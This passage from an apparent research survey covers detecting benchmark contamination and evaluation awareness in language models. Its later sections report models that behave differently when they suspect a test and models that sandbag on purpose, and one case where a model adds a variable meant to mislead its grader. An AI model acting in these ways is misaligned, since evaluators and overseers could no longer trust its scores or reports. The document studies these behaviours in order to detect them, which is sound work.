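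He and colleagues took the contaminated examples from MATH-500 and from the AIME maths competition up to 2024, keeping only problems whose text the model could complete word for word. The clean examples came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, which they describe as newer than the models. Across four models, the detector caught 88% to 96% of the contaminated problems and wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of the clean ones. On rephrased problems, it caught 56% to 93%, while a test based on word-for-word completion caught at most 19%. On French translations, the detector caught 20% to 78%.

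The labels are a weakness because the two groups differ in source, date and probably difficulty, and a model might also settle early on the answer to an easy problem. When He et al. ran the detector on MMLU's maths questions, it flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on those than on the rest. They consider this consistent with reports that MMLU has leaked widely, but a detector of easy questions would produce the same pattern.

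Their injection experiment avoids this problem by using the same items before and after exposure. They fine-tuned a model on the target problems for 32 passes with LoRA, which trains small added matrices whose rank limits how much the model can change. The detector, which stayed fixed, flagged 2.2% of the problems before fine-tuning, 14.9% after fine-tuning at the lowest rank, and 45.1% at the highest.

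This is good evidence that repeated training on items changes how the model answers them. Fine-tuning another copy on different maths problems would show whether the change is specific to the items seen. At the highest rank, the model could reproduce 78.5% of the problems word for word, so at least a third of all the problems were memorised but missed by the detector.

*RADAR* describes a broader classifier for recall, an ensemble trained on 37 measures that include how confidence develops, how specialised the attention heads are and how activations flow through the model. It separated recalled from reasoned responses with 93% accuracy, getting every clear case right and 76.7% of the ambiguous ones. These figures would fit a test of 100 cases, 30 of them ambiguous, with 23 of those classified correctly. If the test was that small, the true rate for ambiguous cases could be anywhere from about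 59% to 88%.

Even a perfect recall detector couldn't establish contamination, because a model can recall answers it learned outside the benchmark. On a knowledge test, a model should recall the capital of Australia, which it may have learned from an atlas. Recall is more suspicious on a maths problem with an unusual numerical answer.

A simpler way to look for recall would be to subtract a model's average activation on reasoning problems from its average on factual questions, which gives a single direction that separates the two. But the two sets also differ in topic and wording, and the direction might represent those differences instead. Similarly, many of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested responded to a few inserted words. Steering would be a stronger test, because suppressing a direction that controls recall should lower accuracy on memorised problems and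 leave accuracy on new ones about the same.

### What a contamination probe may be reading

To test for recognition directly, an auditor can train a linear probe on a model's activations to separate benchmark items from fresh ones. A successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model recognises the benchmark because, as Braun points out, a probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic, date and format.

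This problem is serious in WikiMIA, a standard dataset for testing such methods. The dataset contains Wikipedia text about events before a model's training cutoff and text about later events. Braun trained a classifier on properties such as word choice, length and how predictable the text was to a separate model. The classifier distinguished the two sets with 86% accuracy, using nothing the tested model had computed beyond its initial word embeddings.

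An earlier activation probe scored 69.8 on WikiMIA, on a scale where guessing gives 50. It scored only 54.0 and 51.9 on models with deliberately leaked test items, where the leaked and withheld items came from the same benchmark. Much of its success on WikiMIA may therefore have come from the dates of the texts.

Braun's first requirement is that nobody can tell the two sets apart from the text alone. The surest way to ensure this is to split a pool of items at random before training and leak only one half. Researchers can also commission matching items, as with GSM1k, or use a held-out part of the same corpus. Most benchmarks have no suitable comparison set, so Braun's method can't yet test them.

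The probe must also use only the text before the answer. Otherwise, it could separate the sets by detecting that a contaminated model gets more leaked items right, which would only measure the inflated score again. Auditors keep prompt and response columns separate in a feature table for the same reason.

### Correcting for differences in the text

One correction is to subtract the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's. Braun tried this on simulated activations from a clean model. When the text classifier had 96 inputs, it reached 65% accuracy, and the corrected test gave a false alarm 3% of the time. With 1,200 inputs, the classifier was harder to fit and reached only 57%, so the probe's apparent advantage grew and the false alarm rate rose to 99%.

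Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Differences in the text are already visible in the word embeddings, whereas recognition should require some processing. With $A_\ell$ for the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, the test statistic is:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

The weights $w_\ell$ increase with depth, so $T$ is large if accuracy rises through the model by more than the placebo's accuracy does. Because the weights sum to zero, subtracting the same text-classifier accuracy from every layer would not change $T$.

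The placebo measures how well the probe can detect ordinary text differences at each layer. Braun divides unseen items into two groups by a surface property, choosing the split so that the groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the benchmark and fresh items are, and trains the probe to tell them apart. No item in either group has leaked, so any change with depth comes from the text. The comparison set has to be twice as large as the benchmark set because half of it serves as fresh items and half as the placebo.

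In an invented example with three layers weighted −1, 0 and 1, the probe's accuracies are 53%, 57% and 60%, a rise of 7 points. The placebo's are 53%, 56% and 59%, a rise of 6 points, which leaves only 1 point as possible evidence of recognition. Braun shuffles the "benchmark" and "fresh" labels many times, refitting the probe each time, to judge whether such a difference could be chance.

In a simulation where text differences became easier to read with depth, the uncorrected test gave false alarms up to 72% of the time, compared with about 5% after the placebo correction. The corrected test detected about 80% of planted effects that raised the probe's accuracy by one to two points.

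### Why the audit confirmed no contamination

Braun then tested two small Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The suspect documents came from the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of the models' training data, and the comparison documents came from held-out parts of the same corpus. The text classifier scored close to 50%, so the sets were well matched. None of the four tests detected recognition, which wasn't surprising because the models had seen most of the documents only about once. Both models gave larger values on WikiMIA, but Braun drew no conclusion from this because the two sets could be told apart from the text alone.

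For a stronger test, Braun used models with 1.4 billion parameters that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to the training data with each item repeated either 7 or 50 times. The text classifier scored about 51% on the leaked and withheld items. The results were:

| Copies of each item | Text the probe read | p-value, placebo treated as exact | p-value, placebo's uncertainty included |
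|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The apparent detection, a value of 0.0075, is doubtful because it came from the model with fewer copies, and more repetition should make items easier to recognise. The statistic also changed sign on the same items when the probe read only the question.

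Braun traced the apparent detection to the placebo, whose construction involves random choices that the shuffling test did not account for. When Braun rebuilt the placebo with eight random seeds, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the statistic did under shuffling. For the apparent detection, the ratio was 1.31. Independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total variation was $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times what the test had included. Accounting for this reduces the result from about 2.4 standard deviations from zero to about 1.5.

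These models had seen the items up to 50 times, so the audit missed known contamination. The same result on a model with unknown training data would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the items. Perhaps recognition isn't visible to a linear probe at the points Braun tested, or its effect is too small for the method to detect. Braun leaves open whether models have a familiarity direction at all.

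SAE features come from the same activations, so a search for features that fire more on benchmark items has the same weakness. An auditor might label a feature "familiar problem" when it actually responds to the style of 2021 web pages.

### Tests that use only the outputs

Some tests for contamination need only the probabilities a model gives to each token. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It compares the probability the model gives to each item's text with and without another item from the same dataset placed in front of it. The added item usually makes unfamiliar text more probable because it shows the style and format, but it adds little when the model has memorised the text and can interfere with recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose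 text becomes less probable.

Across 13 models, CoDeC separated training datasets from newer, unseen ones almost perfectly (99.9 on a scale where guessing gives 50). Fine-tuning a model on a dataset consistently raised its CoDeC score above 90%, and 100 items were enough for a stable estimate. But models fine-tuned on MMLU also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions they hadn't seen. Zawalski and colleagues therefore caution that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data, since closely related data can have the same effect.

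Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that this distinction matters a great deal in practice. They tested CoDeC and two versions of dataset inference, which combines weak signs of memorisation from many items and compares them with a reference set. One version needs real unseen items for the reference set, and the other generates its reference items.

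In one task, each method received 2,000 documents from the training or held-out split of one of four data sources and had to determine whether each of four Pythia models had trained on them. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases with real reference items and in 12 with generated ones. CoDeC flagged every split as training data, so it was right only in the 16 cases where that was true. Its near-perfect result in the original study came from comparing different datasets, whereas here the unseen documents came from the same sources as the training documents.

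Across all tasks and 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Even the best method gave false alarms when the reference items differed from the suspect ones. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace openness about training data.

### What a flagged item means

A detector can seem accurate and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are contaminated, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It would flag 40 contaminated items and 95 clean ones, so only about 30% of the flagged items would be contaminated. Deleting all 135 would remove mostly clean items and leave 10 contaminated ones in the benchmark.

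The same detector could still show fairly clearly whether the benchmark as a whole is contaminated. If every item were clean, it would flag about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 135 flags would be very unlikely. But this depends on knowing the false alarm rate for this benchmark. If the benchmark's wording raised that rate from 10% to 13.5%, the detector would flag about 135 items without any contamination. Matched clean items are therefore needed to measure the rate, even when only the whole benchmark is being judged.

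An auditor also needs to know how much contamination the test could have detected. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, describe a detector's strength by $e$, the difference between its average score on seen and clean items divided by the standard deviation on clean items. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a share $\alpha$ of a benchmark has leaked, with a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor needs roughly this many items:

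$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\,e}\right)^2$$

The detector in the example has $e = (0.8-0.1)/0.3 \approx 2.3$, so it would need about 450 items to detect 5% contamination. A weaker detector with $e = 0.5$ would need about 9,900, more than seven times the size of GSM8K's test set, so finding nothing on GSM8K wouldn't rule out a 5% leak. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable when it gives small sample sizes, so they advise simulating the actual test to choose the number of items.

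### An SAE test for a different kind of contamination

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses an SAE to detect contamination from harmful fine-tuning data, not from leaked test items. The method runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It passes the difference through an SAE trained on the original model, removes features that mostly reflect style, and measures the size of what remains.

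Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, some of it harmful. CANARY separated contaminated from clean fine-tuning perfectly even when only 1% of the examples were harmful, while a test based on the model's outputs detected nothing below 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens produced results near chance. This selectivity is useful for finding harmful data, but it suggests that CANARY would miss leaked maths problems, which are also harmless.

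A benchmark audit could compare two versions of a model on identical prompts, so that topic and date can't differ between the two sides. Encoding each version's activation separately and then subtracting the feature values would be safer than encoding the difference between the activations. An SAE is trained on activations, and its labels may not fit a difference between two of them.

### A design for testing SAE features

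To test whether SAE features can detect leaked items, an auditor could contaminate a model on purpose. They would write, say, 2,000 new problems, split them randomly in half, and fine-tune one copy of an open model on ordinary text mixed with one of the halves. They would fine-tune a second, clean copy on the same ordinary text alone, with the same settings and number of steps. Because the split is random, the leaked and withheld problems would differ in topic, format and difficulty only by chance.

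The auditor would then build a feature table for each copy from the prompt tokens alone. With $\bar z_j$ for feature $j$'s average value on a group of problems, the effect of exposure is:

$$D_j = (\bar z_j^{\text{leaked}} - \bar z_j^{\text{withheld}})_{\text{contaminated copy}} - (\bar z_j^{\text{leaked}} - \bar z_j^{\text{withheld}})_{\text{clean copy}}$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.9 on leaked problems and 0.4 on withheld ones in the contaminated copy, while in the clean copy it averages 0.5 and 0.4 on the same two sets. Then $D_j = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The subtraction removes the 0.1 that was due to chance differences between the two sets of problems. The auditor should select features on half the problems, check them on the other half, and repeat the training with new random seeds.

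Shihab and colleagues used a similar design to test output-based detectors. They trained a small Pythia model on 200 leaked reading-comprehension questions, repeated four times, and ran five pairs of contaminated and clean copies. Word-for-word leaks gave the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then questions with their words shuffled. Comparison with the clean copies showed that the apparent signal from leaking only the answers was drift in the baseline.

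Rephrased problems would help show whether a feature responds to a problem's content or its exact wording. A feature that fires on leaked problems but not on paraphrases of them can't reveal a leak that arrived as a paraphrase. The auditor could also train another copy of the model on paraphrases and test it on the original wording, since real leaks are often paraphrased.

As behavioural checks, the auditor would compare accuracy on the leaked and withheld problems and calculate a CoDeC score for both copies. CoDeC should rise in the contaminated copy, but it may also rise for the withheld problems, as it did for unseen MMLU questions. The accuracy gap measures inflation more directly. If there is no gap, a feature may indicate recognition but can't explain an inflated score.

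If there is a gap, the auditor can ablate the candidate features in the contaminated copy. Accuracy on the leaked problems should fall towards accuracy on the withheld ones, while accuracy on the withheld problems should barely change. Ablating matched control features should have much less effect. These results would be evidence that the candidate features contribute to recall. The auditor should also compare the features with a linear probe on the raw activations, because an SAE trained before the leak may have no feature for what the model learned from it. If the leaked problems can be identified with the probe but not with the features, the SAE is probably the problem.

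Features that work on a deliberately contaminated copy may not work on a released model, which may have seen the items only once or twice, in other formats and much earlier in training. The auditor should therefore repeat the experiment with fewer copies of each problem until the features stop working. To apply the features to a public benchmark, the auditor would also need matched items that the model hasn't seen. Braun recommends that benchmark creators set aside a random share of their items for this purpose at release, when it is easy to do, because matched items are hard to get later.

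## Testing whether a model recognises the test or holds back

Cue splits and contamination tests assume that a model answers test items as it would answer the same questions elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test might not. Evaluation awareness is a model's representation, stated or not, that someone is testing it. It matters most for safety tests, which stage a situation to see whether the model does something harmful. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the staging, its score poorly predicts how it will behave elsewhere.

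A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its ability. This is a particular concern in tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers use the results to choose safeguards. Evidence that a model recognises a test isn't evidence that it is holding back, or vice versa, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best, and it can hold back just because a prompt tells it to.

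Recognising the test may be harmless on an ordinary capability benchmark, because the model still has to solve the problems. But recognition could also change how the model works on them, since telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made its responses more structured.

### Features that grew during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals. Anthropic had noticed that the model's outputs increasingly included remarks that a scenario looked like a test as training progressed, and that the model rarely misbehaved when they did. Evaluators could discard those transcripts, but that would only help if the outputs included such a remark every time the model detected signs of a test.

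To look for unstated suspicion, the researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot (a saved version of the model) from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. Then they compared an early snapshot with the final model on the same datasets and ranked features by how much their average activation per token had risen. On four sets of staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, these features reached the top ten:

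| Feature label | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7th | – | – |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | – | 4th | 9th | 1st |

None of them reached the top ten on a set of ordinary chat questions or on a test of flattery. Anthropic interprets the first four as signs that the model increasingly represented the scenarios as artificial.

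The synthetic honeypots give the cleanest evidence because the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone. On the other three sets, they included the model's responses, so a feature could have activated more strongly because the model was already writing about a test. But the honeypots closely resembled training scenarios, so some features may have activated more strongly because the model had been trained on similar prompts. A language model also wrote the honeypots, so "machine-generated text" accurately describes them whether or not the audited model infers that it's being tested.

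The labels also call for some caution. People wrote all five labels in the table, while an automated pipeline produced most of the others. The roleplay feature rose on three of the four sets, and the top ten also included features for colons in JSON files and for structured documents, so training changed more than the model's sense of being tested.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

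The researchers next steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features (the first four in the table and six more with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream"). The other four were contrastive directions, which don't need an SAE. The researchers computed each of these by running two prompts that differed in a single respect, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting one final-token activation from the other.

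They subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction at every token. Ablation would have removed only what was there, whereas this can push an inactive feature below zero. A classifier marked garbled transcripts so that the researchers could exclude them. Without steering, the model never took a misaligned action on any of three test sets:

| Test set | Stated awareness, no steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions under steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
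|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test significantly less often. The effect on its actions was less consistent, and suppressing most directions led to misaligned actions on 1–5% of prompts or none. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features with the same length as the chosen ones. The model's mentions of a test fell less, and it took no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that the size of the push alone causes misbehaviour.

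The random features aren't matched controls, since they probably have nothing to do with office emails or deleted files. The feature "Business email and professional communication", which also rose on the blackmail set, would be a stricter comparison. The random features also don't control for the length of the contrastive directions, which kept their own lengths.

Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations, in which another model acted as the auditor and used 50 starting instructions to try to provoke bad behaviour. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature, or the direction for fictional versus real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The concerning behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions or going along with leading scenarios, and the steered model didn't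 pursue harmful goals of its own.

### Other explanations for the change

Anthropic thinks the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Its researchers acknowledge that a direction might mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, but consider this unlikely because neither the labels nor the contrasting prompts mention good or bad conduct.

That defence is weaker for the most important feature, "Fake or suspicious content", which makes the word "fraud" more likely in the output. Many of the scenarios involve something like fraud, such as deleting audit evidence, so suppressing the feature could make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing inside the story without affecting whether it takes the story to be real. One transcript is evidence against this explanation, because the model wrote that using some private data would violate policy, and then used it anyway, while the feature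 was suppressed. A fairer test would give the steered model emails about real fraud and ask it whether anything in them was wrong.

Steering might also have made the model more careless. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action, or that its reasoning may have become somewhat worse.

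A third possibility is that stating the suspicion affects a model's behaviour more than having it does. Once a model has written "this appears to be a test", that sentence is part of its context and may make it more cautious. The results from the longer conversations fit this explanation about as well as Anthropic's, since concerning behaviour tended to be more common under settings that reduced stated awareness of being tested.

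The researchers also checked whether the features predict behaviour without steering. They sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt, using the earlier snapshot because the final model said it suspected a test so often that too few other responses remained. Among responses that never mentioned a test, the four features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. Predictions based on activations from the prompts alone were even weaker. So the features seem to account for a small part of the variation in behaviour.

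Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4, even under the strongest suppression. Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains some of the newer model's improvement on these tests, but not all of it. That conclusion seems reasonable for the tests Anthropic ran, although steering along a few directions at one strength may not remove everything the model uses to recognise a test.

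### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used contrastive directions again, this time at every layer. It also used a new method that describes activations in English instead of with a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from those snippets alone.

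Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. With $\hat h$ for the reconstruction and $\bar h$ for the average activation, the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that still reconstructed well. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

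An SAE shows only how strongly a feature such as "fake or suspicious content" fired, and someone has to work out what the feature means. NLA explanations can express a complete thought in words. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in a staged scenario, its response never mentioned a test, but one NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

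The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, found a more elaborate case. In a training task that required a script without macros, the model used one anyway and added a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. According to the NLA explanations, the model was reasoning about whoever would grade the script and saw the variable as a way to mislead them, though none of this appeared in its visible output. This is awareness of grading, which can affect a score even if the model has no view on whether the task is real. A grader that searched for the variable would have wrongly accepted the script, but reading the script would have revealed the macro without an NLA.

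### How often the explanations mention a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They chose 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and used a language model to judge whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. If the judge flagged at least one explanation, they counted the transcript as one in which Claude recognised the test. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

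Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and on 16% of runs in a safety test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

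These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each explanation had the same independent chance $q$ of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts marked as aware would be:

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

A share of 26% corresponds to a $q$ of only about 0.6%. With 200 tokens per transcript, the same $q$ would lead to the model being counted as aware on 70% of problems. Mentions of a test probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the true increase would be smaller, but the share still isn't the probability that the model believes it's in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

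Across seven safety and nine capability evaluations, the measured rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on ten. The researchers chose 5% partly because they had found awareness in 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary internal coding work. With so few transcripts, the true rate in ordinary work could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% may be no different, though 26% is harder to dismiss as noise.

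Both of those coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had detected evaluation as a topic rather than a belief about the conversation itself.

On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. This may be partly because the measure used only fifty random tokens, which can easily leave out one sentence in a response of several thousand. Sampling doesn't explain why even tokens next to the statement had explanations that didn't mention a test. Since an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, it can probably also miss one that the model never states.

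### Recognising a safety test and recognising a benchmark

An auditor should interpret the 16% on the destructive-coding test differently from the 26% on SWE-bench Verified. In the destructive-coding test, the worry is that the model avoids deleting files because it suspects a trap. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers counted one explanation as aware because it read "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise the format of a famous benchmark and still fix the bug as it would for any user.

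The 26% doesn't show that SWE-bench scores are too high or too low. It might be a reason to test for contamination, since a model that recognises a benchmark could also have seen its solutions. But a model could remember the format without remembering the answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a GPQA question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower in every rewritten evaluation, although several of the differences were within the noise. An auditor could score both versions to see whether accuracy changes along with awareness. The rewriting must preserve difficulty, and dropping the lettered options, as the GPQA example did, might change it. Keeping the options in both versions would be safer.

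Steering is a second way to check whether test recognition affects scores. Adding the contrastive direction for testing raised measured awareness on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. The six included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, on which the model never stated any suspicion. If adding or subtracting the direction left accuracy on these benchmarks about the same, and steering with random directions did too, test recognition would be unlikely to matter much for the scores.

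### How the explanations can be wrong

NLA explanations often contain invented details. One explanation of a rhyming couplet about a carrot quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Readers can catch such errors by rereading the prompt, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects that way. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore looks for themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

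The verbaliser is also a full language model with its own knowledge. An activation might represent only "bug report for a Django project", and the verbaliser could infer that the text came from SWE-bench. The judge would then count the transcript as showing test awareness even though the tested model had made no such inference. An SAE encoder is much too simple to make that inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser can infer less than a model that can reread the whole transcript, because it sees only one activation.

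Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes what the activation does. In their example, an explanation states that the activation fires on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

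Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth matters for reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true ones usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that reconstruction depends on closeness to the text rather than truth. The deleted claims were all about the text, not the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

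Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it could be responding to the artificial style of the prompts or the formatting of benchmarks. Those cues would also weaken as prompts became more realistic. An auditor could separate style from purpose by writing real requests in exam style and disguising test items as casual messages, then checking whether the explanations follow the style or the purpose. A prompt doesn't always reveal its purpose, so at least some of the disguised tests need a clue to it, such as a request that makes no sense outside a test.

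The best evidence that NLA explanations capture more than the wording of a prompt comes from a toy experiment. A system prompt specified a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the explanation at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering the model along the difference between the two outputs made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than steering along a random direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may simply work like a changed instruction. On their view, the result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The original behaviour also depended on details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's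 public interface.

NLAs outperformed SAEs in one direct comparison. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of the reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The researchers trained both tools on general text, so the SAE may have seen too few examples to learn that idea. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive.

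Simpler tools may be better when the auditor already has a specific question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that did worse than linear probes at classifying the same activations, even though its explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Probes also need far less compute, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. It therefore makes sense to use an NLA on a few transcripts to find out what to look for, then a probe or an SAE feature to look for it across the whole benchmark.

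### Steering a model that holds back

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested probes and SAE features on Llama 3.3 70B. Their main probe separated descriptions of testing from descriptions of deployment with a score of 0.816, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584, and one based on the number of special characters scored 0.598.

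The probe also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, including every prompt in one about insider trading. The researchers suggest that such tests already look artificial to models. But the prompts it marked as tests often had more structured formatting, and it responded to maths questions from real users that resembled exam problems. The probe could therefore be detecting exam-like text, which length and special characters alone don't capture.

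To study sandbagging, Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when prompted to underperform. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25%. A score well below that is already evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model has to recognise many right answers to avoid them so often.

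The researchers then tried to undo the effect and measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested real deployment recovered 83%, while steering with the probes recovered less than 5%. The best of 15 SAE features recovered 25%, and most of the top results came from features related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering with SAE features can partly uncover sandbagging.

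Random guessing would explain these results about as well. A recovery of 25% corresponds to an accuracy of about 26.4%, while guessing would give a recovery of 21.9% and an accuracy of 25%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the best feature's accuracy was only about one standard error above that of a model choosing letters at random. A feature labelled "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)" recovered 21.8% at one strength and 20.7% at another, both close to the recovery expected from guessing.

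Steering may therefore have stopped Llama from following the instruction to avoid right answers without getting it to use what it knew again. An auditor could check this by looking separately at the questions that Llama had answered correctly without the instruction. Accuracy on those questions should be well above 25% if Llama has recovered its ability, but about 25%, as on the other questions, if it is guessing. An overall score above 25% would also suggest recovered ability, and accuracy with the added sentence was about 51%.

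### An auditing game with hidden sandbaggers

Llama was following an instruction visible in the prompt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI trained five models, and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their accuracy on at least one task had to rise by 10 percentage points or more, to prove they still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

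In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. After 160 hours of work, it classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbagging and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it got two of five right. The methods compared as follows:

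| Method | Sandbagging models | Benign models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Missed a sandbagger | Odd habits looked like sandbagging |
| Deception probes | Correctly flagged one model on many tasks | False alarms, for example from double negatives |
| Training on one correct answer from the same task | Restored full performance every time | Sometimes also raised performance |
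| Training on other tasks, or against refusals | Ineffective | – |

The sandbaggers were hard to spot partly because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's outputs. They made mistakes that a weaker model really makes, so the transcripts contained no obvious sign of pretence.

Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They thought the approach showed some promise but found no strong evidence that it would have helped the blue team win. With only five models, a feature is especially likely to match the sandbaggers by chance. There are ten ways to choose two models out of five, so about one unrelated feature in ten would have its two highest averages on the two sandbaggers.

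A feature for errors or hedging could also become more active when a model isn't holding back. A model that finds a question hard may represent doubt about its answer, as may a model trained to imitate a weaker one. An auditor would therefore need to compare the feature's activity in the audited model with its activity in benign models that do equally badly on the same questions. If it rises just as much in the benign models, it indicates difficulty or failure, so the hard-question confound applies here too.

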